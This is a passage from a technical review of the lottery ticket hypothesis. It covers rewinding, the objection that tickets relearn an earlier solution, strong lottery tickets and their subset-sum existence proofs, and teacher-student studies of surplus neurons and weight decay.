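f(x, θ₀) + Δθ · ∂f/∂θ(x, θ₀)

The starting weights determine both f(x, θ₀) and the slopes ∂f/∂θ, so they determine which functions small weight changes can reach. Wentworth calls this set of functions the parameter tangent space. These functions are the new tickets, and training finds one that fits the data.

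Subnetworks play no special part in this version. A solution is a sum of small changes that can involve every weight, so we have no reason to expect most neurons to go unused. But as one commenter pointed out, in the limit of infinite width the function each neuron computes doesn't change during training, so the approximation can't explain how networks learn new features.

The straight-line test is also evidence against the restatement for the networks in the table. If a network's output were linear in its weights, the usual loss functions would be convex, so the loss halfway between two solutions could not exceed the average of their losses. Two copies trained from the same start would then pass the test. The copies of ResNet-20 and ResNet-50 fail it badly, so training must take them well outside the region where the linear approximation holds.

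In the comments on Wentworth's post, Daniel Filan objected to the popular summary because Frankle and Carbin had shown only that a subnetwork can learn the task alone, not that SGD "finds" one within the full network. Wentworth thought the narrower claim was probably true but that a lottery was a poor analogy for it. Filan then pointed out that, according to research on linear mode connectivity, even the narrower claim fails for large networks. Rewinding doesn't resolve Filan's first objection, since it too tests subnetworks only in isolation.

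### Tickets that repeat an earlier solution

A mask from iterative magnitude pruning comes from full training. For ResNet-50, it has over 25 million entries, each recording whether a weight ended up large or small. A ticket therefore starts with a good deal of information about where the dense network (the one with all its weights) finished. In *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020) argued that tickets succeed because they merely relearn the solution that pruning had already found.

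One study compared three kinds of sparse network with the same mask: the pruned network with its trained weights, tickets trained from the dense network's early weights, and networks trained from random weights. For ResNet-50 with 80% of its weights removed, the tickets ended training at an average distance of 39 from the pruned network, compared with 216 for the randomly started networks. Error stayed low along the straight line from the pruned network to the tickets, but not along the line to the randomly started networks.

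The tickets also made predictions similar to the pruned network's, disagreeing with it on 9.4% of ImageNet images, compared with 20.3% for the randomly started networks. Pruned networks that came from different dense networks disagreed with it on 16.2%, so similar accuracy doesn't explain the tickets' agreement. Combining several networks' predictions helps most when the networks make different mistakes. Five tickets together gained only about half a point over a single one, while five independently pruned networks gained over two.

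Similarity alone doesn't prove that tickets succeed because they return to an old solution. Two good training runs might end up close together for some other reason. Maene and colleagues therefore tried to prevent the return. During each round of pruning, they added a penalty to the loss:

penalty = λ × average of cos²(θ, θᵣ) over all earlier solutions θᵣ

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the current weights and an earlier solution, computed over only the weights the mask keeps. The penalty is zero when the two are at right angles and largest when they point in the same or opposite directions. With λ set to 2, training could still reach low loss, but only in new directions.

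With the penalty, tickets disappeared even in large-batch training, where the method normally works, and the original starting weights did no better than random ones. Networks with random starting weights were equally accurate with and without the penalty, so it hadn't simply made training harder. Penalizing only the most recent solution sent the network back to the one before it. Reversing the sign of λ, which pulled the weights towards earlier solutions, produced tickets even in small-batch training, though they were less accurate than rewound ones.

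This also explains why stability matters, since pruning and retraining can return a network to an earlier solution only if SGD's randomness doesn't lead it to a different one. At the usual batch size, the solutions from successive rounds were almost at right angles, while with large batches the angles between them were very small. Maene and colleagues disagree with Evci and colleagues on one point, having found an error barrier between successive solutions after very light or very heavy pruning. A ticket may therefore return to the same region without ending in quite the same place.

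### What the objection leaves standing

The lottery ticket hypothesis is only that winning tickets exist, regardless of how they are found. The objection instead undermines the hope of finding one without first training the dense network. Maene and colleagues limit their conclusion to tickets from iterative magnitude pruning, since another method might find tickets that don't depend on an earlier solution.

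The mask alone isn't enough either, because it often fails with fresh random weights. *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* (2025) traces this failure to symmetry. Suppose either of two weights could do a job equally well, and the first ends up doing it in one network. The mask then keeps the first and removes the second, but training from another random start may favor the second. Rearranging the mask to suit the new starting weights improved the sparse network's accuracy on new examples. So a mask from a trained network can contain information about the task that is useful with other starting weights, but only if its entries line up with the roles the neurons will take.

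In *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets*, Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2021) asked how many reported tickets had only beaten a poorly trained full network. They trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with a very low learning rate. After 78 epochs, roughly what Frankle and Carbin had used, the full network reached 88.0% accuracy and the ticket 87.1%, a gap of 0.9 points. After 160 epochs, the gap was 2.2 points, with the full network at 89.6% and the ticket at 87.4%. With 160 epochs and a higher learning rate, the full network reached 92.3%.

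Ma and colleagues then drew up a stricter definition. A "jackpot" ticket has to come close to the accuracy the full network reaches at its best learning rate, and clearly beat both the same mask with fresh weights and a small dense network with the same number of weights. A ticket that passes the other tests but matches the full network only at a learning rate where the full network performs below its best is a "secondary prize". They tested several types of network on four datasets and found no clear jackpot tickets, though MobileNet-v1 on CIFAR-10 came close. Secondary prizes were common on small datasets, but there were none on ImageNet or a reduced version of it.

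VGG-16 failed for a different reason from ResNet-20. With 91.4% of its weights removed, it still matched the full network, but it did just as well when it started from new random weights. Liu and colleagues had found the same with lighter pruning.

The researchers also compared which weights were large before and after training. At low learning rates, the largest 10% at the start overlapped with the largest 10% at the end more than chance would predict. At high rates the overlap was no greater than chance, which would explain why the original starting weights stop helping at those rates. This fits the view of Evci and colleagues that tickets work because they start near a solution. Ma and colleagues treated rewinding as a separate technique and found that it consistently improved accuracy, so these results don't count against it.

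### The cost of finding tickets

Finding a lottery ticket takes far more computation than it saves, though part of the appeal of tickets was that training a small network from the start would take less. Ma and colleagues count 11 rounds of 160 epochs each, or 1,760 epochs, to remove about 90% of the weights. They found that one-step pruning, which takes less computation, did as well as the iterative method on networks without residual connections (links that skip over layers). It did better on the networks they tested on ImageNet, though neither method produced a ticket there.

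An alternative is to choose the mask before training. SNIP multiplies each weight by its gradient and removes the weights whose products are closest to zero, since removing them should change the loss least. *Picking Winning Tickets Before Training by Preserving Gradient Flow* (2020) argues that SNIP scores each weight in isolation, although removing one weight can greatly change the gradients of others. The paper's method, GraSP, is designed to keep the gradients large after pruning so that the sparse network can still learn.

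Randomly shuffling either method's mask within each layer doesn't reduce accuracy, so both methods seem to find only how many weights each layer should keep, not which ones.

Arora and Teuscher (2025), in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, blamed the practice of scoring weights one at a time. Their method searches for the whole mask at once. It trains the dense network briefly (7.5 epochs for ResNet-20), freezes the weights, and gives each one a probability of being kept. Gradient descent then adjusts these probabilities so that the sparse network's outputs resemble those of the frozen dense network. A second term in the loss holds the number of kept weights near a target. Finally, the method keeps the weights with the highest probabilities and trains them as usual.

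Arora and Teuscher compared the methods on ResNet-20 networks trained on CIFAR-10, with 1.44% of the weights left. SynFlow is another method that prunes before training. The quick version of Concrete Ticket Search takes an eighth of the time to search.

| Method | Total epochs, including final training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative magnitude pruning with rewinding | 3,058 | 80.9% |
| Concrete Ticket Search | 320 | 80.3% |
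| Concrete Ticket Search, quick version | 180 | 79.0% |
| SynFlow | 161 | 70.2% |
| SNIP | 160 | 67.7% |
| GraSP | 160 | 62.6% |

With 99.3% of the weights removed, Concrete Ticket Search reached 74.0% accuracy in 7.9 minutes, while iterative pruning with rewinding reached 68.3% in 95.2 minutes. Shuffling the mask reduced accuracy here, so the choice of individual weights mattered.

This bears on the objection about relearning because the dense network had received only a few epochs of training, so a useful mask doesn't require a finished dense solution. But the search still depended on some early training, and these subnetworks fell more than ten points short of the 91.7% accuracy that a full ResNet-20 can reach, so they aren't winning tickets by the original definition. They are the best available at extremely small sizes, which are the only sizes where the method is clearly more accurate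 than rewinding.

Another way to reduce the computation is to search for tickets when a model is already being retrained repeatedly. In active learning, a model selects which examples people should label next, and developers retrain it from scratch after each new batch of labels. In *One Loop, Two Gains*, Tscheschner, Veas and Masana (2026) added a pruning step to each round. The resulting networks matched their dense counterparts with up to 95% of the weights removed, and the pruning added almost no computation. They write that outside such settings, iterative magnitude pruning has mostly been used for analysis because it requires so much computation.

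Even if finding a ticket took no computation, using it might not save much time, because it is unclear how far current hardware can benefit from scattered missing weights. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, cite this problem and the difficulty of finding tickets in advance, and conclude that the lottery ticket approach has not become a practical method. They still think the hypothesis holds broadly, but that is a generous assessment because few tickets passed the stricter tests of Ma and colleagues. Jeffares and van der Schaar see its value in what researchers have learned from it about sparsity and training, and in its influence on other ways of making networks more efficient to run.

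Frankle has come to a similar view. In a 2023 interview that Jeffares and van der Schaar quote, Frankle said people shouldn't work on lottery tickets as a research area because it isn't "the most interesting problem out there". But Frankle also said the original paper still has lessons for how to do science.

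## Random networks that work after pruning alone

A strong lottery ticket is a subnetwork of a random network that performs well without any training of its weights, unlike winning tickets and rewound subnetworks, which must still be trained.

Zhou and colleagues found the first evidence of such subnetworks. They trained a network, made a mask that kept its largest final weights, and applied the mask to the starting weights without training them. An untrained network gets about 10% of MNIST digits right by chance, but the masked one got nearly 40%. Keeping only large weights that hadn't changed sign during training raised this to 80%. Setting all the remaining weights in a layer to the same size, with their original signs, raised it to 86%. The best mask of this kind reached only 41% on CIFAR-10.

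These masks still came from a trained network. Zhou and colleagues also learned masks directly, by giving each frozen random weight a probability of being kept and adjusting the probabilities with gradient descent. The method reached 65.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019), Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues suspected that drawing a new random mask at every step limited the method's accuracy, and replaced the draw with a fixed rule. They also conjectured that a large enough random network contains an untrained subnetwork as accurate as a trained network with the same number of weights.

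### Edge-popup

Their algorithm, edge-popup, trains a score for each weight and never changes the weights themselves.

1. Give the network random weights and freeze them.
2. Give every weight a score, which also starts out random.
3. In each layer, keep the weights with the highest scores (the top 30%, for example) and treat the others as zero.
4. Run a batch of training examples through this subnetwork and measure the loss.
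5. Adjust the scores of all the weights, including the removed ones, by gradient descent.
6. Go back to step 3. At the end of training, the top-scoring weights form the subnetwork.

Step 5 needs a trick. A tiny change to a score usually leaves the same weights in the top 30%, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. Edge-popup therefore ignores the selection when it calculates the corrections, a shortcut called the straight-through estimator. For a weight w that connects one neuron to another, the update is

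new score = old score − α·g·w·z

where z is the first neuron's output, g is the rate at which the loss rises with the second neuron's input, and α is the learning rate. Suppose g is −0.5, so that a larger input would reduce the loss, and z is 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, a weight of 0.3 gains 0.03 in score and a weight of −0.3 loses 0.03. A removed weight that would repeatedly have helped can in this way climb back into the subnetwork, which gives the algorithm its name. (The frozen weights need not be random, and researchers have since run edge-popup on a network that had memorized its training data.)

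On CIFAR-10, Ramanujan and colleagues found the most accurate subnetworks when they kept between 30% and 70% of the weights. A subnetwork with very few weights can't compute enough, while keeping nearly all of them leaves the random network almost unchanged. They also point out that the number of possible masks is greatest when half of the weights are kept. In a wide enough version of Conv-6, an untrained subnetwork with half of the weights was as accurate as the full network after training. Subnetworks of the same size were also more accurate when they were chosen from a wider network.

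Their best-known result uses Wide ResNet-50, a version of ResNet-50 with wider layers, on ImageNet. The table compares trained networks with random subnetworks that keep 30% of the weights.

| Network | Weights in use | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, trained | 21.8 million | 73.3% |
| ResNet-50, trained | 25 million | 76.1% |
| Wide ResNet-50, trained | 69 million | 78.1% |
| Subnetwork of random ResNet-50, equal-sized weights | 7.6 million | 68.6% |
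| Subnetwork of random Wide ResNet-50, equal-sized weights | 20.6 million | 73.3% |
| Subnetwork of random Wide ResNet-50, normally distributed weights | 20.6 million | 68.0% |

On this harder task, the untrained subnetwork of Wide ResNet-50 is slightly smaller than a trained ResNet-34 and matches its accuracy, but only when all the random weights in a layer have the same magnitude and differ only in sign. When the weights are drawn from the usual normal distribution, the subnetwork's accuracy is more than five points lower. Even the same-magnitude version is almost five points less accurate than a trained Wide ResNet-50.

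### The first existence proof

Ramanujan and colleagues supported their conjecture with a simple argument. If a given subnetwork has even a tiny chance of being good enough, a network with enough subnetworks will almost certainly contain a good one. The argument applies to infinitely wide networks and doesn't show how wide a finite network must be.

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020) gave the first proof for networks of finite width in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They proved that, for any target ReLU network with ℓ layers and weights within certain limits, a random network with 2ℓ layers and enough neurons very probably contains a subnetwork whose output stays within a small error ε of the target's on every input of bounded size. The required width grows only polynomially with the size of the target and with 1/ε. The subnetwork has as many weights as the target, up to a constant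 factor.

The proof builds the target one weight at a time. A weight w turns an input x into w·x, which can be written as

w·x = ReLU(w·x) − ReLU(−w·x)

Two hidden neurons can therefore replace the weight, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs. With enough random neurons, some pair will have nearly the right incoming and outgoing weights, and a mask can remove the connections to all the others. Each layer of the target needs an extra layer for these neurons, so the random network is twice as deep as the target.

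Waiting for a lucky pair for every weight takes an enormous number of neurons. Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata (2020), in *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need*, write out the width that the proof requires for each extra layer. For a target with n neurons per layer and a failure probability of at most δ, it is about

n² · (64ℓ²n³/ε²) · log(2n²ℓ/δ)

For a two-layer target with 100 neurons per layer, an error of 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure, the bound is about 4 × 10¹⁵ neurons. Edge-popup succeeded with networks only a few times larger than the trained ones they matched, so the bound was far too large to explain the experiments.

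### Adding up random numbers

The proof uses more random weights than necessary because it matches each target weight with a single random value close to it. Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, instead approximate each target weight with a sum of several random values.

Suppose the target weight is 0.451 and we draw ten random numbers between −1 and 1:

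0.613, −0.872, 0.348, −0.137, 0.906, −0.481, 0.229, −0.714, 0.065, −0.293

We can include or leave out each number, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sums, counting the empty one. The table shows how close these sums come to the target.

| Numbers added together | Possible choices | Closest sum | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | 0.348 | 0.103 |
| Two | 45 | 0.613 − 0.137 = 0.476 | 0.025 |
| Three | 120 | 0.348 − 0.137 + 0.229 = 0.440 | 0.011 |
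| Any number | 1,024 | 0.450 | 0.001 |

The best sum uses seven of the numbers:

0.613 − 0.872 + 0.348 + 0.906 − 0.481 + 0.229 − 0.293 = 0.450

We would need about 1,000 draws on average to find a single number this close to the target. The advantage of using sums grows as we demand more precision. An eleventh number would roughly halve the typical error, because it would double the number of sums while barely widening the range they cover. Halving the error with single numbers takes twice as many draws.

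George Lueker had proved a general version of this in 1998. For some constant C, if we draw at least C·log(2/ε) random numbers between −1 and 1, with probability at least 1 − ε every number between −0.5 and 0.5 is within ε of the sum of some subset of them. Pensia and colleagues adapted this to ReLU networks, where each random number becomes the product of a hidden neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, and the mask determines which products are included in the sum. The same group of random neurons can be used for every neuron in a layer of the target network, because the mask can keep a different subset of the group for each one.

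With d neurons per layer in the target, the required width falls to about

C·d·log(d²ℓ/min(ε, δ))

In the earlier example, this is about 1,450 neurons times the constant C. The random network still has twice the target's depth. Orseau and colleagues independently found another way to make the number of neurons needed per target weight logarithmic. They assemble each target weight from pieces of decreasing size, much like the digits of a binary number, and draw the random weights from a distribution with many values near zero to supply the small pieces.

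Pensia and colleagues also showed that their bound is nearly optimal for two-layer networks. A network with N weights has only 2ᴺ masks, and there must be enough masks to approximate every possible target. Counting the targets gives a minimum width proportional to d·log(1/ε).

To test the method, they trained a two-layer MNIST network with 500 hidden neurons to 97.19% accuracy and replaced each of its 397,000 weights with the sum of a subset of about 21 random numbers. The accuracy stayed at 97.19%. Finding the subsets took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores, and together they contained about 3.7 million random numbers, or nine for each weight. A strong ticket built this way is smaller than the random network but much larger than the target. Lueker's theorem doesn't limit how many numbers a sum may use, so Natale, Ferré and Giambartolomei (2024), in *On the Sparsity of the Strong Lottery Ticket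 Hypothesis*, studied a version in which the subset must have a given size.

Other researchers have extended the theorems to more realistic networks. Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025), in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, covered transformers without normalization layers. They also ran edge-popup on random versions of the language model GPT-2. When they enlarged some of the starting weights, as their proof suggested, the loss approached that of trained models. Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets*, covered weights stored with limited precision, as on real computers. A subset of such weights can sometimes match a target weight exactly.

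### Finding the subnetwork

The subset-sum method starts from a target network that already solves the task. Kumar and colleagues point out that this target exists only for the proof and is unknown in practice. Malach and colleagues showed that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find the best subnetwork for every dataset. Practical methods such as edge-popup are therefore not guaranteed to find the tickets that the theorems prove exist.

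Tsayag and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates*, search without the straight-through estimator. They multiply each frozen weight by a gate, a number between 0 and 1:

gate = max(0, min(1, μ + noise))

Training adjusts μ and draws new random noise at each step. Because the gate can take values between 0 and 1, its effect on the loss has a usable gradient. The noise also gives a closed gate a chance to reopen. A penalty on the expected number of open gates pushes the network to use fewer weights. After training, the method drops the noise, keeps the weights with positive μ and removes the rest.

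On CIFAR-10, this method found a subnetwork of a random Wide ResNet-50 with 88% accuracy after removing 90.5% of the weights. Tsayag and Lindenbaum report the same accuracy for edge-popup with 50% removed. They give no result for edge-popup at 90%, so its accuracy there is unknown. The 88% is also modest for a subnetwork that keeps more than six million weights, since a trained ResNet-20 is more accurate with less than a twentieth as many. On image transformers, the method reached 76% after removing 90% of one model's weights. It reached 80% after removing half the weights of another model, which reaches 87.3% when trained.

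*Double-Scoring* (Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness of edge-popup, which requires someone to choose in advance how many weights each layer keeps. Even a three-layer network with only 950 weights allows over 18 million combinations of these numbers. The method gives each weight a second, dummy score, ranks all the scores in a layer together and keeps a fixed share of them. The dummy scores it keeps add nothing to the network, so the number of real weights kept in each layer can change as the scores train.

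They tested it on FashionMNIST, a set of small images of clothing. With 90% of the weights removed, double-scoring reached 78.0% accuracy and edge-popup 77.7%, a difference well within the variation between runs. At equal size, the main benefit of double-scoring in this test was that it didn't require anyone to choose a number for each layer. Masks from iterative magnitude pruning, applied to the untrained starting weights, reached 64.2%.

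### Why existence doesn't explain training

Malach and colleagues concluded that pruning a random network is as powerful as adjusting its weights. Orseau and colleagues then asked whether pruning might be "the most important task of gradient descent". The existence theorems don't settle this question, because their proofs don't involve gradient descent. They show only that a suitable mask exists, and for a network the size of LeNet-300-100, the number of possible masks has about 80,000 digits.

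Pensia and colleagues' theorem also applies to every target of a given size at once. If a random network is wide enough to contain a good digit classifier, it also contains one that gets nearly every digit wrong, provided that both are within the theorem's limits. Both subnetworks are there at the start, so the reason ordinary training reliably produces the good one must lie in how it changes the weights. It also adjusts all the weights together instead of selecting a mask.

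The theorems also reveal little about which neurons a trained network uses. As with winning tickets, a sparse mask can leave every neuron in use. In the subset-sum construction, if each of 100 neurons in the next layer selects about half of a group of random neurons, almost every neuron in the group will be selected at least once.

Removing whole neurons is a much weaker operation. Malach and colleagues proved that, in a wide enough two-layer random network, it achieves about as much as training the outgoing weights and leaving the incoming weights random. A network with fixed random incoming weights can need exponentially many neurons, or enormous outgoing weights, to approximate a single ReLU neuron whose incoming weights can take any value. Ordinary training can avoid this problem because it also changes the incoming weights, and therefore what each neuron responds to.

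## Networks wider than their task requires

Nobody knows the smallest number of neurons that could classify photographs well, so it is hard to say how many of an image classifier's neurons are surplus. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a network, called the student, to reproduce the outputs of a small network with fixed weights, called the teacher. A student with as many hidden neurons as the teacher can copy it exactly, so any neurons beyond that number are surplus.

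### Students that share out their teacher's neurons

In *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) trained two-layer student networks with K hidden neurons on the outputs of teacher networks with M hidden neurons. The inputs were random, each example was used only once in training, and the teacher's outputs contained a little noise.

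In the first experiments, they fixed every outgoing weight at 1 in both networks and trained only the student's incoming weights. The neurons used a sigmoidal activation, an S-shaped function that levels off at both ends. For a long stretch of training, every student neuron resembled every teacher neuron about equally. Then the student neurons specialized, each coming to match a single teacher neuron, and the error dropped sharply. In students wider than the teacher, K − M neurons had no teacher neuron left to match. For a small learning rate η and noise of size σ, the final error was about

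error ≈ (σ²η/2π) · (K − M + M/√3)

The error therefore grows with the number of surplus neurons. For a two-neuron teacher, the last bracket is about 1.15 with a two-neuron student and 4.15 with a five-neuron student, so the wider student's error is 3.6 times as large.

The fixed outgoing weights explain this. Two student neurons that matched the same teacher neuron would together contribute twice as much as it does, so they can't divide its contribution between them. A surplus neuron is harmless only if its incoming weights are zero, and the noise in the answers keeps moving them away from zero. Goldt and colleagues found no case in which weight decay helped the wider students.

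Training both layers reversed the result. In one run, the teacher had two neurons, each with an outgoing weight of 4, and the student had five. Two of the student's neurons came to match the first teacher neuron and the other three came to match the second, so none was idle. The outgoing weights in each group added up to about 4. Noise gave each copy its own small errors, which averaged out when the copies were added together. Goldt and colleagues call this the denoising solution. With a one-neuron teacher, the student's error is proportional to 1/K, where K is the number of neurons in the student, so a student with ten neurons has a tenth of the error of a student with one.

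SGD did not always find this solution. Large students sometimes got stuck for a long time with their neurons unevenly divided among the teacher's. With ReLU neurons, the final error didn't change as the student got wider, perhaps because these students didn't specialize in the same way. Better ReLU solutions existed, and a student started at one would have stayed there, but training from small random weights didn't reach them.

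Theorists still often fix the outgoing weights to keep the mathematics manageable. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026), for example, leaves trainable outgoing weights to future work. Conclusions about surplus neurons in networks with fixed outgoing weights may not carry over to ordinary networks, since Goldt and colleagues' student networks could use their extra neurons only when the outgoing weights were trained.

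### Surplus neurons with no outgoing weight

In *Luck Matters*, Tian, Jiang and colleagues (2019) describe a different outcome, in which the surplus neurons drop out. They studied ReLU students with more neurons than their teacher, for example five or ten times as many. For two-layer networks, they proved what happens if one student neuron starts close to each teacher neuron and the others start far from all of them. The close neurons converge to the teacher's neurons, while the outgoing weights of the others shrink to zero. This happens because the close neurons soon account for the teacher's output, so the others have nothing left to contribute. Tian and colleagues suggest that lottery tickets consist of the neurons that happen to start close to the teacher's.

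The proof assumes that the teacher's neurons are rarely active on the same inputs, and that every student neuron is either the one match for a teacher neuron or far from all of them. The second assumption rules out two student neurons starting close to the same teacher neuron, which is the case where they might share its function.

Tian (2019), in *Student Specialization in Deep Rectified Networks With Finite Width and Input Dimension*, made no such assumption about the starting weights and examined what a student must look like once it has learned the task. A ReLU neuron's output is flat where its summed input is negative and slopes where the sum is positive, so it has a crease where the sum is zero. If the student computes the same function as the teacher, the two functions must have their creases in the same places. At least one student neuron must therefore line up with each teacher neuron,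 and any other creases in the student must cancel out. A student neuron alone at a misplaced crease must have an outgoing weight of zero, because no other neuron can cancel its contribution. Several neurons that share a misplaced crease can keep large outgoing weights, such as 5 and −5, if their contributions add up to zero.

The simplest version of the theorem assumes that the gradient is zero at every training example, which noisy answers would prevent. The theorem also requires enough other student neurons to be active around each crease for a mismatch there to affect the gradient.

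In Tian's experiments, student networks had up to ten times as many neurons as their teacher networks, and student neurons that resembled no teacher neuron had small outgoing weights. Students quickly matched the teacher neurons with large outgoing weights but took much longer to match those with small ones. Students exactly as wide as the teacher could in principle have copied it, but they got stuck despite long training. Wider students matched more of the teacher's neurons.

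These results are compatible with those of Goldt and colleagues, because under Tian's theorem any number of student neurons can line up with the same teacher neuron. A surplus neuron can end up as one of several copies or with no outgoing weight. The theorem doesn't determine which, as that depends on how the neurons develop during training.

### Alignment, unlocking and racing

Pinson follows this development in ReLU networks with one hidden layer that sort inputs into two classes. Pinson treats the direction of a neuron's weights separately from their size and identifies three processes.

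The first is alignment. At each moment, a neuron's incoming weights turn towards a target direction, given by a vector γ. This vector is the sum of the inputs that pass the neuron's gate, each weighted by the network's current error on it, with inputs from the class the neuron supports added and those from the other class subtracted. Neurons that start in similar directions let through mostly the same inputs, so they have similar targets. As they turn, their gates become more alike, until the whole group shares one target. The outgoing weights have only two possible targets, since they can either raise the first class's score and lower the second's or do the reverse.

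Pinson calls the second process unlocking. If δ is the angle between a neuron's incoming weights and its target, the gradient turns the weights in proportion to sin δ and lengthens them in proportion to cos δ. A neuron almost at right angles to its target therefore turns quickly and hardly grows. As it gets closer, its growth takes over. Let a be the neuron's size, again the product of its incoming and outgoing weight lengths. For small starting weights, and as long as the network's errors are still large,

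a(t) ∝ exp(λ · ‖γ‖ · cos δ · t)

where λ is the learning rate and t is time. Suppose this phase lasts long enough for a perfectly aligned neuron to grow a thousandfold. If the angles stay fixed, a neuron with cos δ = 0.9 grows about 500-fold in the same time, and one with cos δ = 0.5 only about 32-fold.

The third process is racing. As the largest neurons in a group reduce the error, γ shrinks for the whole group and every neuron in it grows more slowly. A small early lead in alignment can therefore become a lasting difference in size.

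Alignment produces neurons that can be merged, because two ReLU neurons with the same direction and sizes of 3 and 1 together compute the same thing as one neuron of size 4. Racing produces small neurons that can be pruned with little effect. One group can contain both kinds. A neuron that loses a race still contributes to the output, because its growth slows but doesn't reverse. If it reached half the winner's size, it makes half the winner's contribution.

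Pinson tested the theory by training a network with 250 hidden neurons on 200 grayscale CIFAR-10 images, with airplanes and cats in one class and cars and birds in the other. With very small starting weights, a neuron's angle to its target, measured before training, predicted much of its final size. The angle at step 500, just before the loss fell, predicted it very well. In this run, Pinson could merge the 250 neurons into 150.

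The pattern was weaker with conventional starting weights, and weaker still with 2,000 images instead of 200. The growth formula suggests that starting size matters because larger weights affect the output sooner, so the errors begin to fall sooner and the best-aligned neurons have less time to outgrow the others.

It is also not fully possible to predict early in training which neurons will win. In an artificial dataset with four clusters of inputs at different distances from zero, four groups of neurons aligned at different speeds, and the loss fell in four steps. Pruning the smallest neurons after the first drop could have removed a group that had barely begun to align. On more complex data, the target directions also change once the loss has fallen, so a neuron that was badly aligned at first may later catch up.

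### Dormant neurons

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes a sharper version of the race, in which the starting weights are close to zero. A neuron is dormant while its weights are too small to affect the output much, and active once they are large enough to do so. All neurons start dormant, and training then alternates between two steps.

1. Each dormant neuron turns towards the direction in which its output correlates best with the network's remaining error. This correlation is its utility. The neurons don't affect each other at this stage, and the first to build up enough utility over time becomes active.
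2. The active neurons adjust together until the loss stops falling. This changes the remaining error, and with it the utility of every neuron that is still dormant.

The loss therefore stays level for long periods and drops suddenly when a neuron activates. The process ends when the loss reaches a minimum or no dormant neurons are left. If a few neurons can solve the task, the others can stay dormant permanently. An active neuron can also become dormant again if the joint adjustment brings its weights back near zero.

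How far the leading neuron gets ahead of the others depends on the activation function. In the equations of Kunin and colleagues, a dormant ReLU neuron's percentage growth rate depends on its utility but not its size. With a squared activation, which outputs the square of the neuron's sum, the percentage rate is also proportional to the neuron's size. Suppose two neurons have the same constant utility but start with weights of length 0.01 and 0.009. When the first reaches a length of 1, the second has reached 0.9 with ReLU but only about 0.08 with the squared activation.

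This theory gives the clearest reason to expect idle neurons in a wide network, but it is an approximation for very small starting weights. Kunin and colleagues proved that it becomes exact only for a simple type of linear network, although it also closely matched their simulations of several other types. Neurons can also activate together in groups rather than one at a time, as in their analysis of modular addition.

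### Weight decay and identical neurons

Suppose training produces several neurons that do the same job. Whether weight decay favors keeping them all depends on how the total penalty changes with how many there are.

Suppose n neurons have incoming weight vectors that all point in the same direction, and outgoing weight vectors that also share a direction. For each neuron, let r be the length of the incoming vector and a the length of the outgoing one. Together the neurons must contribute a fixed amount C to the output, and each contributes C/n. Weight decay is equally strong on both layers, so each neuron's penalty is proportional to a² + r².

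A ReLU neuron's contribution is proportional to a·r, so each neuron needs a·r = C/n. For a given product, the sum of the squares is smallest when a and r are equal, which makes it 2C/n. The total for all n neurons is

n · 2C/n = 2C

The number of neurons cancels out, which is why ten copies had the same penalty as one neuron in the earlier example. The total penalty is also the same when the copies contribute unequal shares of the output.

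With a squared activation, doubling r quadruples the neuron's output, so the condition becomes a·r² = C/n. The sum of squares is now smallest when r² = 2a², which gives a³ = C/(2n) and a penalty of 3a² for each neuron. The total is

n · 3 · (C/(2n))^(2/3) = 3 · (C/2)^(2/3) · n^(1/3)

The penalty therefore grows as the cube root of n. For example, let C be 2. A single neuron has a = 1 and r² = 2, for a penalty of 3. With eight copies, each has a = 0.5 and r² = 0.5, so it contributes 0.25 and has a penalty of 0.75. Together they contribute the required 2, with a total penalty of 6, twice that of the single neuron. The penalty is smaller when the shares are unequal. Splitting the contribution evenly between two neurons raises the penalty by 26% over a single neuron, but only by 15% if one of them contributes nine tenths of the total.

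The same difference appears during training. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives equations for ReLU neurons in which weight decay gradually makes a and r equal. Once they are equal, all neurons with the same direction and the same sign of outgoing weight grow or shrink at the same percentage rate, so a copy a tenth the size of another stays a tenth the size. With a squared activation, the gradient makes large copies grow at a higher percentage rate than small ones, while weight decay shrinks all of them at the same rate. The largest copy tends to replace the others, which shrink toward zero.

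These results depend on the assumptions. If the outgoing weights of ReLU neurons are fixed at 1 and only the incoming ones decay, each copy needs r = C/n. The total penalty is then C²/n, so weight decay favors as many copies as possible.

The neurons must also be copies. Suppose two ReLU neurons are active on the same inputs, each with a contribution of length 1, but their incoming weights are 60 degrees apart. Their combined penalty is 4, while a single neuron with the same total effect on those inputs would have a contribution of length √3 and a penalty of about 3.46. Weight decay therefore favors aligning the incoming weights of such neurons, even though it doesn't favor one copy over several.

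The outgoing weights matter in the same way when a network has several outputs. If two outputs need the same signal, two neurons that each serve one output have a total penalty of 4, while one neuron that serves both has a penalty of about 2.83. *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (2023) calls this effect neuron sharing. But in modular addition, neurons with the same frequency can differ in phase, so they aren't copies in this sense, and the cube-root rule doesn't apply to them directly.

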